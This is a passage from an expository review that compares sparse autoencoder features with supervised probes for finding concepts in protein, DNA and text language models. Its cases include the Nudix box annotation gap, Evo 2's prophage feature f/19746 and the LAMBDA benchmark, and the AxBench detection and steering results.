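Other features represent things that biologists know about but that Swiss-Prot doesn't mark in a usable form. One group of three features matched no concept, but their strongest examples were glycosyltransferases, enzymes that transfer sugars. Another unmatched feature responds to the hexapeptide beta helix, a structural motif that Swiss-Prot doesn't annotate and that occurs in proteins with quite different functions.

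Some unmatched features may not reflect biology. Bulloni and colleagues say that unexplained features in DNA language models may capture real but undocumented patterns or accidents of the training data, such as the proportion of the letters G and C. Protein models could have similar problems. For example, if a training set contains thousands of nearly identical proteins from one family, a feature that recognises the family will lower the error even if the pattern it responds to does nothing in a cell.

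So the share of unmatched features is a poor estimate of how much a model encodes that biologists don't know. To find the features that encode something new to biologists, researchers have to work out what each unmatched feature responds to and then rule out the explanations above.

### Names from a language model

Because the database covers so few features, Simon and Zou had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describe what activates each of 1,200 features drawn at random. For each feature, Claude received about 40 proteins on which the feature ranged from inactive to very strong, along with the positions where it was active and everything Swiss-Prot records about each protein, including the written descriptions that the matching couldn't use.

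To test the description, Simon and Zou gave Claude a second set of proteins with the same kind of information but no feature strengths. Claude used its description to predict the feature's maximum strength in each protein. The median correlation between predicted and true values was 0.72, so a typical description accounted for about half of the variation. The quality of a feature's description correlated only weakly (0.11) with how well the feature matched Swiss-Prot, so the method seems to work for features outside the annotated concepts too.

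This result is limited evidence about uncharacterised proteins. All the test proteins came from Swiss-Prot, so Claude could rely on names, families and functions that curators had already recorded. For a protein without such an entry, it would have little besides the sequence. Simon and Zou also excluded features that activated strongly in too few proteins, which would probably exclude a feature for a motif confined to one obscure family.

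The third limit is that the test proteins covered the range of activation strengths much more evenly than the database does, so a description can do well in the test and still be far too broad for searching the database. For example, a description that correctly picks out 27 of 30 active proteins and wrongly picks out 1 of 10 inactive ones has a precision of 27/28, or 0.96. At the same rates, among 100,000 proteins of which 1,000 activate the feature, it would pick out 900 of those and 9,900 others, and its precision would fall to 0.08.

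Automatic naming has since grown in scale. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses a dictionary for ESMC, a protein model with 6 billion parameters. At layer 60, each amino acid has an activation of 2,560 numbers, which the dictionary rebuilds from exactly 64 of its 16,384 features. GPT-5 agents wrote a biological description of every feature and sorted the descriptions into 14 categories.

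| Category | Features |
|---|---|
| Structural motifs | 3,096 |
| Ligand-binding sites | 2,984 |
| Domains | 2,254 |
| Membrane association | 1,938 |
| Disorder (regions without a stable shape) | 1,431 |
| Catalytic function | 1,189 |
| Interaction sites | 1,003 |
| Compositional bias (an unusual mix of amino acids) | 967 |
| Chemical modifications after the protein is made | 698 |
| Repeats | 284 |
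| Sequence motifs | 269 |

These eleven categories account for 16,113 features, which leaves 271 for the other three. Even if one of those three was for features the agents couldn't explain, it held less than 2 per cent of the dictionary.

In InterPLM, by contrast, the database matched fewer than one feature in five. ESMC is a far larger model, and its features may well be clearer. But a match requires agreement with annotations that people made independently of the model, while a description requires only that a language model can write one. A language model trained on the biological literature will tend to describe features in terms of known biology, so a plausible but wrong description could hide a feature that represents something new. The descriptions are useful for deciding which features to look at, but each one is a hypothesis until somebody tests it on new proteins.

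### One missing annotation

One of Simon and Zou's features activates on a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short, conserved stretch of sequence that binds metal ions in a family of enzymes called Nudix hydrolases. Claude's description of this feature was among the best, with a correlation of 0.98.

Simon and Zou looked at the proteins that activated this feature strongly. Swiss-Prot listed a Nudix box in all of them except B2GFH1, so the scoring counted that protein's activation as a false positive. They found that the sequence around the active position was very similar to the labelled examples. InterPro, another database, records a Nudix motif somewhere in the protein.

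This is good evidence that Swiss-Prot had a gap, but weaker evidence that decomposition was needed to find it. InterPro already had the missing annotation, and it classifies proteins largely by comparing their sequences with known patterns. Reviewers on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, asked why the protein in *InterPLM* had no annotation, and whether BLAST, the standard tool for finding similar sequences, or TrEMBL's automatic annotation would have supplied one. They noted that the feature would be most useful where those tools suggest nothing.

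A probe might have found the gap too. "Nudix box" is a named concept with plenty of labelled examples, so a researcher could have trained a probe on them and inspected its confident false positives. The dictionary's advantage here is mostly convenience, because she can check the false positives of thousands of features without first deciding which concepts to probe.

In a second, similar case, a feature that covers about 80 amino acids in the peptidase S1 domain was active on a protein that Swiss-Prot doesn't list as having the domain, though other databases do.

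In the third case, a feature responds to certain bacterial glycosyltransferases, most of which have no annotated binding sites. In one protein that does, the sites for a sugar compound and a magnesium ion are right next to the positions where the feature is active. Simon and Zou used this to suggest where the same sites lie in the unannotated proteins. A probe could not have made predictions for so many proteins from one labelled example. But the predictions depend on the binding sites being next to the positions where the feature is active throughout the group, and the reviewers asked whether the proteins are so similar that an ordinary sequence comparison would give the same result.

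Simon and Zou did not test any of these predictions in a laboratory, and they write that the binding sites would need further validation. The confirmation for the Nudix box and peptidase S1 came from other databases.

### Evidence from outside the database

Researchers can test whether a model uses a feature, even one without a name, by changing the feature's strength. Simon and Zou did this with three features that respond to the repeats in collagen, a protein in which every third amino acid is glycine. They took a short sequence containing a glycine, hid the amino acid three places later, and raised the three features on the visible glycine only. The model then gave glycine a higher probability at the hidden position as well. Features that respond to glycine in general changed the prediction only at the position where they were raised. In a longer sequence, the effect of the collagen features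 continued over several repeats and faded at around the fifth.

The result shows that these features affect how ESM-2 continues a pattern. Simon and Zou chose this example because success is easy to measure, and they tested only a few sequences. For a feature that might represent an unknown binding site, it is much less clear what change in the predicted sequence would count as success.

Intervening on the model also can't show that a feature matters in a living cell, but laboratory measurements can, and they already exist for many proteins. In a deep mutational scan, researchers make many variants of one protein, usually changing a single amino acid in each, and measure how well each variant works. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compared such scans with features that match known annotations, such as a kinase domain or a binding site for ATP, the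 molecule that supplies cells with energy. For each variant, it counted the positions at which a feature was weaker than in the original protein. Variants with more of these positions had lost more function in the laboratory, although the autoencoders were not trained on the scans.

This is probably the most promising kind of test for features without a name. It compares a measurement of function with the feature's strengths, so nobody has to know what the feature represents. If silencing an unmatched feature coincided with a loss of function in several proteins, it would be worth finding out why. But the published result concerns features with known annotations, so it supports the method and not yet any particular unknown feature. A mutation that disturbs the whole protein would weaken many features at once. To rule out this simpler explanation, an unmatched feature would have to predict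 the damage better than other features active at the same positions.

Other researchers start from a measured property and look for features that predict it. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* studied the temperature at which nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, lose their shape. It trained a protein model on measured temperatures and then decomposed the model's activations. Features associated with high temperatures pointed to amino acids already known to stabilise nanobodies, including those that form disulfide bonds, and to others that nobody had characterised. Finding known stabilisers makes the new candidates more credible, but they remain unconfirmed because the correlation could also arise if related nanobodies share both the amino acid and the stability. Interpreting the features relied heavily on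 manual analysis by experts.

In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) also use features of protein models to generate hypotheses. When a feature is predictive but has no known functional association, they propose that it plays a role in an unknown mechanism, and they provide tools for visualising it.

In this approach, the researcher labels an outcome she can measure, such as melting temperature, and the dictionary supplies candidate causes that she didn't have to name. A probe trained on the same temperatures would also predict stability, perhaps more accurately, but it would combine all the causes into a single direction. However, the search finds only features relevant to outcomes that somebody has measured.

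Researchers differ in how much new biology they expect to learn from these features at present. In one study covered by MIT News, the features mostly tracked protein families and certain functions, including metabolic processes. Gujral, who worked on the study, expected that looking inside models could teach biologists something new once the models become much more powerful. Simon and Zou are less cautious and write that they recovered potentially new motifs. Both views can be right, because a motif only has to be a consistent pattern without an annotation to count as "potentially new".

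### Putting labels into training

To learn a dictionary whose features match known biology, one can use annotations during training instead of afterwards. An ordinary sparse autoencoder may mix several biological concepts in one feature, since its training rewards only sparsity and accurate reconstruction. *ProtSAE* (2025) adds annotation data and knowledge about protein domains to the training so that chosen features represent chosen concepts. It also forces some activations and rescales features to try to keep the reconstruction accurate.

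A feature trained this way has a name from the start, which removes the laborious step of finding one. It also avoids some of the mismatches in InterPLM, where the same label was too broad for some features and too narrow for others. This helps researchers who want to steer a protein model towards zinc binding or check whether a prediction depended on it.

These features also have a probe's limits, including its inability to reveal a motif that nobody has described. Missing annotations also do more harm in training than in scoring. In InterPLM, the missing label on B2GFH1 slightly lowered the Nudix feature's score but did not change the feature itself, so the feature could still expose the mistake. If training had treated that protein as a negative example, it would have pushed the feature to be inactive on it. One missing label among many correct ones would have little effect. But where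 annotators have missed most members of an obscure family, the feature could learn to exclude the family and so reproduce the database's error.

A hybrid dictionary could still find new concepts through any features it leaves free. To test whether it finds as many as an unguided dictionary of the same size, one could withhold a few known concepts, such as the Nudix box, from the training annotations and check how often they reappear among the free features.

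## Viral DNA in bacterial genomes

Biologists know much less about phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, than about the proteins in Swiss-Prot, though Swiss-Prot also has gaps. Some phages insert their DNA into the bacterium's chromosome, and the cell copies this inserted DNA, called a prophage, along with its own genes. Phages also move genes from one bacterium to another, so microbiologists who study the spread of antibiotic resistance want to know where the prophages are.

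Prophages are far more common in some bacterial species than in others. *Seasonal Occurrence, Population Diversity, and Mobilome Features of Environmental Vibrio parahaemolyticus* reports prophages in 38 of 39 samples of that bacterium, which causes food poisoning. *CRISPR spacer profiling and prophage mining reveal diverse bacteriophages* found likely prophages in only 130 of 735 genomes of *Streptococcus mutans*, which contributes to tooth decay.

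### Why phage genes lack labels

Most phage genes have no known function, because copying labels from similar genes often fails for phages. Phages mutate quickly, so related genes soon stop looking alike. They also exchange stretches of DNA, so one part of a phage genome may closely match a known phage while the part next to it matches nothing.

Even a close match may not reveal what a gene does, because the matching gene's function may also be unknown. *Characterization of a temperate bacteriophage isolated from the ruminant-derived Streptococcus bovis/equinus complex* describes a phage with 58 predicted genes. All but two closely resembled genes from prophages in related bacteria, yet 24 of the 58 had no predicted function.

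*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) reports that phage databases remain biased towards phages of common human pathogens. This is probably because laboratories mostly grow and sequence bacteria that make people ill. In the *Streptococcus mutans* genomes, only 47 of 186 likely prophage regions matched a known virus. Of these, 19 matched phages of *Staphylococcus*, a different genus that includes common pathogens. The two genera may share related phages, or the database may contain many *Staphylococcus* phages.

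"Prophage" is a named concept with many labelled examples, so a researcher can train a probe for it. But neglected bacteria have unlabelled regions, and annotators have missed some prophages in well-studied bacteria.

The most accurate detection programs search for known phage genes. One, geNomad, combines this search with a neural network that classifies the DNA sequence directly. Other programs use general signs, such as how densely the genes are packed and how often they switch between the two strands of DNA. All of these programs can confuse prophages with other mobile elements, stretches of DNA that move between genomes and often use the same machinery to insert themselves.

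### Evo 2 and feature f/19746

*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, introduces Evo 2, a language model for DNA trained to predict the next letter of a genome from the letters before it. Evo 2 has a 40-billion-parameter version trained on 9.3 trillion letters and a 7-billion-parameter version trained on 2.4 trillion. The training data included phages but excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. The peer-reviewed version, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, appeared in *Nature* in March 2026, but the details below come from the preprint.

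The model's training data did not label prophages, but annotation influenced the training in other ways. Brixi and colleagues selected animal and plant DNA from around known genes, and in the later stages of training they added tags that name the species.

They worked with Goodfire, an interpretability company, to train a sparse autoencoder on one billion activations from the smaller version. Half the activations came from the DNA of bacteria and archaea, and half from the DNA of organisms such as animals and plants. Each activation has 4,096 numbers, and the dictionary has 32,768 features. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* explains that the team tried several layers and focused on layer 26 of 32 because its features looked the most biologically interesting at first inspection. Known biology therefore influenced the choice of layer, much as Swiss-Prot influenced the choice of dictionary in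 InterPLM.

The autoencoder is a variant of TopK called BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features across a whole batch instead of in each activation. With a batch of 16,384 activations and an average of 64 active features per activation, it keeps the 1,048,576 largest scores in the batch, so one activation might have 20 active features and another 150.

The dictionary learned its 32,768 features without labels, but Brixi and colleagues needed labels to find a feature for prophages. They ran geNomad on 100 randomly chosen genomes, cut out stretches of 100,000 letters around the phage regions it labeled, and computed each feature's average strength inside and outside those regions. The difference was largest for feature number 19,746, or f/19746.

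This selection rule can pick out a feature that misses most prophages. Suppose one feature has a strength of 0.8 in every prophage, another has a strength of 10 in a tenth of them, and neither is active anywhere else. Their average strengths across prophages are 0.8 and 1.0, so the rule would select the second feature, which misses nine prophages out of ten.

Brixi and colleagues then compared the feature's strength in phage regions with its strength in bacterial stretches of the same length. They appear to have used the same 100 genomes, so the comparison doesn't test the feature on new data. They also looked at a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, using annotations from RefSeq, a public sequence database. The feature was active on the annotated prophages, including CPZ-55, a decayed prophage that can no longer produce viruses. This is better evidence because the annotations did not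 come from the program used to select the feature, but it covers only one, very well-studied genome.

### Unannotated regions and CRISPR spacers

The feature was also active in places that geNomad had not marked as phage. Brixi and colleagues show the three places with the strongest activation among the 100 genomes. These contained genes typical of prophages, such as genes for integrases, which insert DNA into a chromosome. They could be prophages that geNomad missed, but other mobile elements carry integrase genes too. Three hand-picked examples can't show how often the feature is right outside annotated regions.

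The most informative tests involve CRISPR arrays, where bacteria store DNA fragments copied from past invaders such as phages. Each fragment, called a spacer, is different, and the spacers are separated by copies of a short sequence called the repeat. In *E. coli*, feature f/19746 was active on the spacers. It might have been responding to phage DNA that Evo 2 had memorised, so Brixi and colleagues altered the array and measured the feature's activity again.

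| Change to the array | Activation of f/19746 |
|---|---|
| None | Active on the spacers |
| Each spacer scrambled | Same pattern |
| All repeats replaced by one scrambled sequence | Lost on the first two spacers |
| Each repeat replaced by a different scrambled sequence | Pattern lost |

The scrambled spacers rule out memorisation for this array, because they no longer match any phage. Brixi and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 associates CRISPR spacers with phage sequences. The third row suggests that it recognises spacers by the repeats around them. Evo 2 processes sequence in one direction, so it can't recognise a made-up repeat as a repeat until it has occurred more than once. This would explain why the feature was inactive on the first two spacers and active on later ones.

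The same tests show that "prophage" is an imprecise name for the feature. A scrambled spacer isn't viral DNA, and even a natural spacer is a short fragment in the bacterium's own defence system. Searching for prophages with f/19746 is therefore likely to produce false positives at CRISPR arrays.

### A comparison on 80 genomes

*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for DNA language models, includes a direct comparison between f/19746 and a classifier trained on the same model's activations. Lindsey and colleagues collected 80 bacterial genomes from 47 species, containing 386 prophages that experts had located.

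The classifiers' training data were short DNA fragments, half from phages and half from bacteria. The bacterial half excluded every genome with a stretch of at least 200 letters that was at least 90 per cent identical to a known phage, to keep out viral DNA. A prophage unlike any known phage would pass this filter, so the training data probably contain some prophage fragments labelled as bacterial.

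On DNA fragments of 8,000 letters, a linear probe on Evo 2 reached a Matthews correlation of 0.974, compared with 0.704 on a version of Evo 2 with random weights. For GENERanno, a smaller model trained on bacteria, the scores were 0.979 with trained weights and 0.418 with random weights. Much of the signal therefore comes from what the models learned in training. Lindsey and colleagues also shuffled the letters in every test fragment, which keeps the letter proportions but destroys the order. The scores fell to between 0 and 0.13, so the classifiers can't have relied mainly on letter proportions.

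Scanning a whole genome is much harder, because most of it is not phage. The Evo 2 classifier, a small neural network that takes fixed activations as input, found 76 per cent of the phage regions but also flagged 12.5 per cent of the bacterial ones. If 50 of 1,000 regions were phage, it would flag about 38 of them and 118 bacterial regions, a precision of 0.24. Lindsey and colleagues rescaled the scores within each genome, smoothed them along the chromosome, merged neighbouring hits and discarded short ones. This reduced the false positive rate to 1.2 per cent, with recall at 74 per cent, and would raise precision in the same example to 0.77.

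They applied the same kind of clean-up to f/19746.

| Method | Matthews correlation on the 80 genomes |
|---|---|
| geNomad | 0.794 |
| PHASTER, a search for known phage genes | 0.786 |
| Classifier on Evo 2 activations | 0.680 |
| Classifier on ProkBERT-mini, a small model trained on bacteria and viruses | 0.658 |
| Evo 2 feature f/19746 | 0.636 |

The trained classifier scores only 0.044 higher than the feature. This is a good result for the feature, which is a single number at each position, while the classifier uses all 4,096 numbers and was trained on thousands of labelled fragments. The feature also scores higher than classifiers trained on three of the six other DNA models in the benchmark. All of these scores may be slightly too high, because Lindsey and colleagues searched for the best clean-up settings for each model and don't describe a separate set of genomes for this tuning.

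geNomad is a better choice than either approach for someone who only wants to find prophages. It scored higher than both, and Brixi and colleagues needed its output to find f/19746. But geNomad has an advantage on this test because many of the reference prophages come from well-studied bacteria, so the benchmark doesn't show which method would work best on bacteria whose phages resemble nothing in the databases.

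The feature also behaved very differently from genome to genome, which its average score does not show. In some genomes, f/19746 was active on the prophages and almost nowhere else. In others, it was weakly active all along the chromosome, or active in a few places unrelated to prophages. A biologist with a new, unannotated genome would not know which of these patterns to expect.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Evo 2 may have been trained on too little DNA from some groups of bacteria, or that it may encode prophages through several features, of which f/19746 is one. The second explanation fits the feature splitting and absorption described earlier, in which specific features take over some cases that a general one would otherwise cover. The selection rule may also have contributed, since it favors a high average even if the feature is inactive in many prophages. One could test the second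 explanation by fitting a small probe to several dozen features. If the probe did well in the genomes where f/19746 fails, other features in the dictionary would contain the missing signal.

### Candidates outside the reference set

The scans also flagged regions that the experts had not marked. Lindsey and colleagues pooled the predictions of seventeen models and kept the regions that at least two models predicted. They then reviewed the genes in each of the 305 remaining candidates by hand.

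| Verdict | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Likely phage | 22 |
| Possible phage | 92 |
| Weak phage signal | 113 |
| Genomic island or integrative conjugative element (two other kinds of mobile DNA) | 31 |
| Genomic island | 16 |
| Unlikely phage | 31 |

One of the likely phages is a region of about 44,000 DNA letters in the bacterium *Gordonia iterans*. Fourteen models flagged it, and it would be hard to explain as anything other than a phage because it has eight genes for a phage's head, ten for the tail, three for the connection between them and three for bursting the host cell.

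These candidates came from supervised methods. Lindsey and colleagues attribute them to the DNA language models, which they had all trained on labelled fragments. But they don't list the seventeen models, and their final ranking also has seventeen methods, including geNomad and other conventional programs, so some of the support may have come from those programs. Either way, classifiers trained with labels found likely members of a known class that the expert annotation had missed. Finding them didn't require a dictionary, and finding the missing Nudix box might not have either.

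Only 7 per cent of the candidates were likely phages, and agreement between models was weak evidence that a candidate was one. Among the candidates that at least ten models supported, nine were likely phages. Lindsey and colleagues count 22 candidates in this group, but the verdicts they list for it add up to 27, so the share of likely phages is between 33 and 41 per cent. The models had similar training data, so they could easily make the same mistakes.

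In the review, a region counted as a likely phage only if at least 10 per cent of its genes were recognisable structural genes, such as those for heads and tails. A phage whose structural genes resemble nothing in the databases would have been rated a weak or unlikely candidate, so the 22 are new examples of a familiar kind of phage.

If all 22 are real, the reference set should contain 408 prophages and has 95 per cent of them. If the 92 possible phages are real too, it has 77 per cent. Lindsey and colleagues therefore consider their scores conservative.

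### Probes and features for antibiotic resistance

In *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*, Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026) used the same layer and dictionary to look for genes that make bacteria resistant to antibiotics or more harmful to their hosts. They searched metagenomic data, which come from sequencing all the DNA in a mixed sample, such as the contents of a chicken's gut.

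As their main control, they paired each resistance gene with a negative example from the same genome, with a similar length and proportion of the letters G and C. A probe therefore couldn't succeed by recognising the species or the letter proportions.

| Task | Probe | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance genes | Linear | 0.888 |
| Resistance genes | Attention | 0.977 |
| Resistance genes in simulated short reads of about 300 letters | Linear | 0.898 |
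| Virulence genes | Linear | 0.833 |
| Generated DNA, labelled by its prompt | Linear | 0.599 |

Both types of probe compute a score at every letter and combine these into one score for the region. The linear probe takes a plain average, while the attention probe learns which positions to weight more heavily. Suppose a gene of 1,000 letters lies in a region of 5,000, with a score of 2 at each position inside the gene and −1 elsewhere. The plain average is −0.4, which would count as "no resistance gene". If the attention probe gave the gene 90 per cent of the weight, the result would be 1.7. The weighting probably explains part of the attention probe's advantage, but the linear probe was also trained on labels for individual letters, and the attention probe on one label for each region.

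In the last row, the labels describe the prompts rather than the generated sequences. An earlier Evo model generated these sequences from prompts containing pieces of natural DNA. A sequence counted as positive if its prompt was associated with resistance, but nobody had tested whether the generated DNA made bacteria resistant. The probe's F1 was 0.663. Since half the examples were positive, answering "yes" every time would have given 0.667. The Evo model may not have continued the resistance prompts with resistance-related DNA, or the probe may have missed something in the sequences. The score doesn't show which.

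Guntoro and colleagues also searched the dictionary for features related to resistance. Two of them, 10921 and 30695, were more active on genes for resistance to macrolides, a family of antibiotics, than on other resistance genes. Because they chose and displayed these features on the same data, they call them candidates rather than validated features. Even if none of the 32,768 features were related to macrolides, about 44 would still average three standard errors higher on the macrolide resistance genes than on the others by chance.

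They found the probes more consistent than the features, but they caution that the comparison was unequal because they had trained the probes on this kind of data but used an existing dictionary. On short reads, the dictionary's reconstruction error was about 25 per cent of the error from replacing the activation with zeros. A dictionary trained on such reads might do better. *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* trained its own dictionaries for a different task, separating real from false reports of large changes in human DNA. It trained them on Evo 2 activations around the reported changes, then used labels to see which features were associated with real or false reports.

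### Features in human and other genomes

The human genome has many more annotations to compare features with. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* scored dictionaries for Evo 2 in 55 evaluations of annotated concepts. The features were more interpretable than the raw activations in 42 of them, with an F1 above 0.7 in 26 of those. Dictionaries trained on several species and on longer stretches of DNA recovered human concepts better. This benchmark supports using a dictionary over raw activations, as InterPLM did for proteins, but it doesn't show that features would beat a probe trained on labels for the same concepts.

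Brixi and colleagues searched animal genomes in several ways that depend on annotation to different degrees. They used the annotated human genome to find features for exons, the parts of a gene that the cell keeps when it makes a protein. They scored each feature by adding its strength at every position inside the annotated exons and subtracting three times its strength at every position outside. If a feature is equally strong wherever it is active, its score is positive only when more than three quarters of its active positions are inside exons. They then applied the features to the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in Evo 2's training data, and reported that the features mapped the structure of its genes. The mammoth genome is an unlabelled region in the sense used earlier, though a probe trained on human exons could be applied to it in the same way.

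For harmful mutations, the researchers made their own labels by introducing mutations into human genes by computer. They looked for features that responded to two kinds of mutation that usually ruin a protein, but not to milder ones. Three features did so, and the researchers scored one on 500 sequences they had not used to select it.

Their search for binding motifs used labels only at the end. Proteins called transcription factors switch genes on and off by binding to short DNA sequences near the start of a gene. Brixi and colleagues ran 1,000 human sequences from such regions through the model and, for each feature, collected the 31 letters around every position where it was active. They then measured how consistent the letters were at each place in these windows:

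information = 2 − entropy

The result is 2 bits if the letter is always the same, 1 bit if it is one of two equally common letters, and 0 if all four are equally common. They ranked features by how sharp their patterns were, inspected the best ones by hand, and only then compared them with a database of known motifs. The features they present closely resemble known motifs, but a sharp pattern with no match would also have ranked highly. This search could therefore have found an unnamed motif, whereas the search that produced f/19746 could only find features for regions geNomad recognised.

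A dictionary can also reveal a problem that nobody was looking for. *Decode-gLM* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Nucleotide Transformer, another DNA model, and matched the features to more than 100 kinds of annotation. One signal corresponded to an enhancer from cytomegalovirus, a human virus, although the developers had excluded viral genomes from the training data. Tracing the signal led to contamination in the reference databases. The enhancer was already known and annotated, so a probe for it could have detected the same signal, but someone would first have had to suspect that it was there.

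## Text tasks with known and unknown concepts

In the DNA experiments, classifiers trained with labels did somewhat better than single features, but each comparison covered only one or two properties. Text allows much broader comparisons because labelled datasets are plentiful and language models can generate more of them. Two studies from early 2025 tested sparse autoencoders on more than 600 known concepts, and in both studies simple methods beat the autoencoders. Other researchers replied that decomposition is most useful for finding concepts that nobody has specified yet, which neither study set out to test.

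### Probes on 113 labelled tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes/no tasks about text, such as judging whether a named athlete plays basketball, whether a headline ran on the front page, or whether one sentence follows from another. They ran each text through Google's Gemma-2-9B and recorded the last token's activation at layer 20, where ordinary probes worked best.

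The ordinary probes used the raw activation. They were logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The feature probes used Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma models. For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues compared every feature's average strength on the positive and negative training examples, kept the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most, and fitted a logistic regression to those.

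Researchers hoped that features would help when labels are scarce or unreliable. A raw activation in Gemma-2-9B has about 3,500 numbers, so a probe trained on 50 examples can fit many accidental patterns. A probe restricted to 16 meaningful features can fit far fewer.

When many autoencoders are tested, one may beat the ordinary probes on a given test set by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose among methods without using the test results. They trained every method, picked the one with the best score on validation data, and applied it to the test set. They did this once with the five ordinary methods and again with the feature probes added. The change in test score measures how much the feature probes help.

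| Condition | What varied | Effect of the feature probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | Picked on 14 of 113 tasks; average score slightly lower |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No improvement at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 per cent positive | No improvement at any ratio |
| Label noise | 0 to 50 per cent of training labels flipped | No improvement at any level |
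| Shifted test data | 8 tasks with altered test texts | Often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resemble the test data, so picking a method by its validation score makes little sense. In these conditions, Kantamneni and colleagues compared one feature probe directly with logistic regression.

The feature probes did better on some individual tasks, and in the harder conditions the researcher would have picked one on up to 40 tasks. But these choices didn't raise her average score, so she had no reliable way to tell when a feature probe would help. Across eight autoencoder designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, the newer ones scored slightly higher, but the trend was not statistically significant.

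One of the shifted tasks shows that a feature's name can mislead. The task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, but the test sentences were in French. The best feature, described as "mentions of living rooms", had a ROC-AUC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the feature was most active on the English version and didn't activate at all on the French one. "The English phrase 'living room'" would have been a better name, but no one could have known this from English examples alone.

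They also checked whether irrelevant features caused the drop in scores. They had a language model rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, then dropped the least relevant ones. This raised the score on the French sentences by 0.024 and on another shifted task by 0.052, but the shift had lowered both scores by much more. The main problem was that even the relevant features didn't carry over to the shifted data.

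An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for feature probes on a single dataset, using each feature's maximum strength over the whole text instead of its strength at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of tasks on which feature probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. But only the feature probes had access to the whole text in this comparison. When the team also trained attention probes on the raw activations of the whole text, the share fell to 8.7 per cent.

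### Finding errors in the labels

Features looked more useful for finding problems in the datasets. One dataset, CoLA, labels English sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it conflicted with the labels did look ungrammatical. They had three language models judge 1,000 sentences and treated the majority verdict as correct. By this standard, 25 per cent of CoLA's labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the single feature was more accurate than a probe on 128 features, which was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the raw activations.

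That result is weaker than it looks. On all the sentences together, the three classifiers and the original labels were each about 75 per cent accurate. To average 75 per cent, a classifier that is right on half of the mislabelled quarter must be right on only 83 per cent of the rest, while one that is right on a fifth of that quarter must be right on 93 per cent. So the feature's advantage on the mislabelled sentences came with a disadvantage on the others. A coin flip would get half of the mislabelled sentences right, and a classifier that copied the labels perfectly would get none. The language models may also have been wrong, because native speakers in an earlier check disagreed with only 13 per cent of the labels.

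The better evidence for the feature is that it led the researchers to particular sentences with doubtful labels, although logistic regression also led them to such sentences.

The same thing happened with a dataset of texts written by people and by ChatGPT. The feature that best separated the two had a ROC-AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues then ran the ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it was also most active on punctuation.

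An ordinary probe can therefore reveal an unsuspected shortcut if the researcher looks at what activates it on unlabelled text. A dictionary is more convenient because public tools already list the texts that activate each feature. A probe also combines everything it uses into one direction, so the strongest shortcut could hide a weaker one, whereas a dictionary can list both as separate features.

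### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) took 500 concepts from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope features, so every concept had a feature that was supposed to represent it. For each concept, a language model wrote texts that expressed it, and the researchers combined these with texts that didn't, giving 144 training examples. The test set also included hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense.

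They measured detection by ROC-AUC. For steering, a language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on fluency, relevance to the instruction and presence of the concept. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0. The results in the table are averages over two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
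|---|---|---|
| Difference of means (average positive activation minus average negative one) | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Feature chosen with the training labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts, with no activations | 0.914 | not tested |
| Feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The feature whose description matches a concept is much worse than a probe at detecting it, scoring 0.245 lower. Using labels to choose the feature closes 0.222 of this gap. So the dictionary usually contained a good feature for the concept, but the published descriptions pointed to a different one. The test therefore measures the dictionary and its descriptions together. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions tend to mention particular words and miss more abstract ideas, and that this partly explains the poor result.

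Word counts alone scored 0.914, so most of the concepts can be identified from the vocabulary of the texts. Detection on *AxBench* is therefore easy, and a more sophisticated method has little room to do better.

The methods rank differently on steering. The linear probe is excellent at detection but steers worse than either kind of feature. Similarly, the birth-year probe discussed earlier predicted years well, but swapping activations along its direction had no effect. Prompting steers far better than all of them, which is unsurprising because the models are trained to follow instructions, and a user who wants an answer about the Golden Gate Bridge can ask for one.

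In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer a partial rebuttal, reporting that features can steer almost as well on *AxBench* as LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model by training small additional matrices. LoRA scored 0.615 in Wu and colleagues' tests, so this would be a large improvement on 0.165. However, the result depends on a supervised procedure for selecting and describing the features, so the dictionary can supply useful directions for known concepts, but finding them requires labels.

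### Harmful requests and a change of priorities

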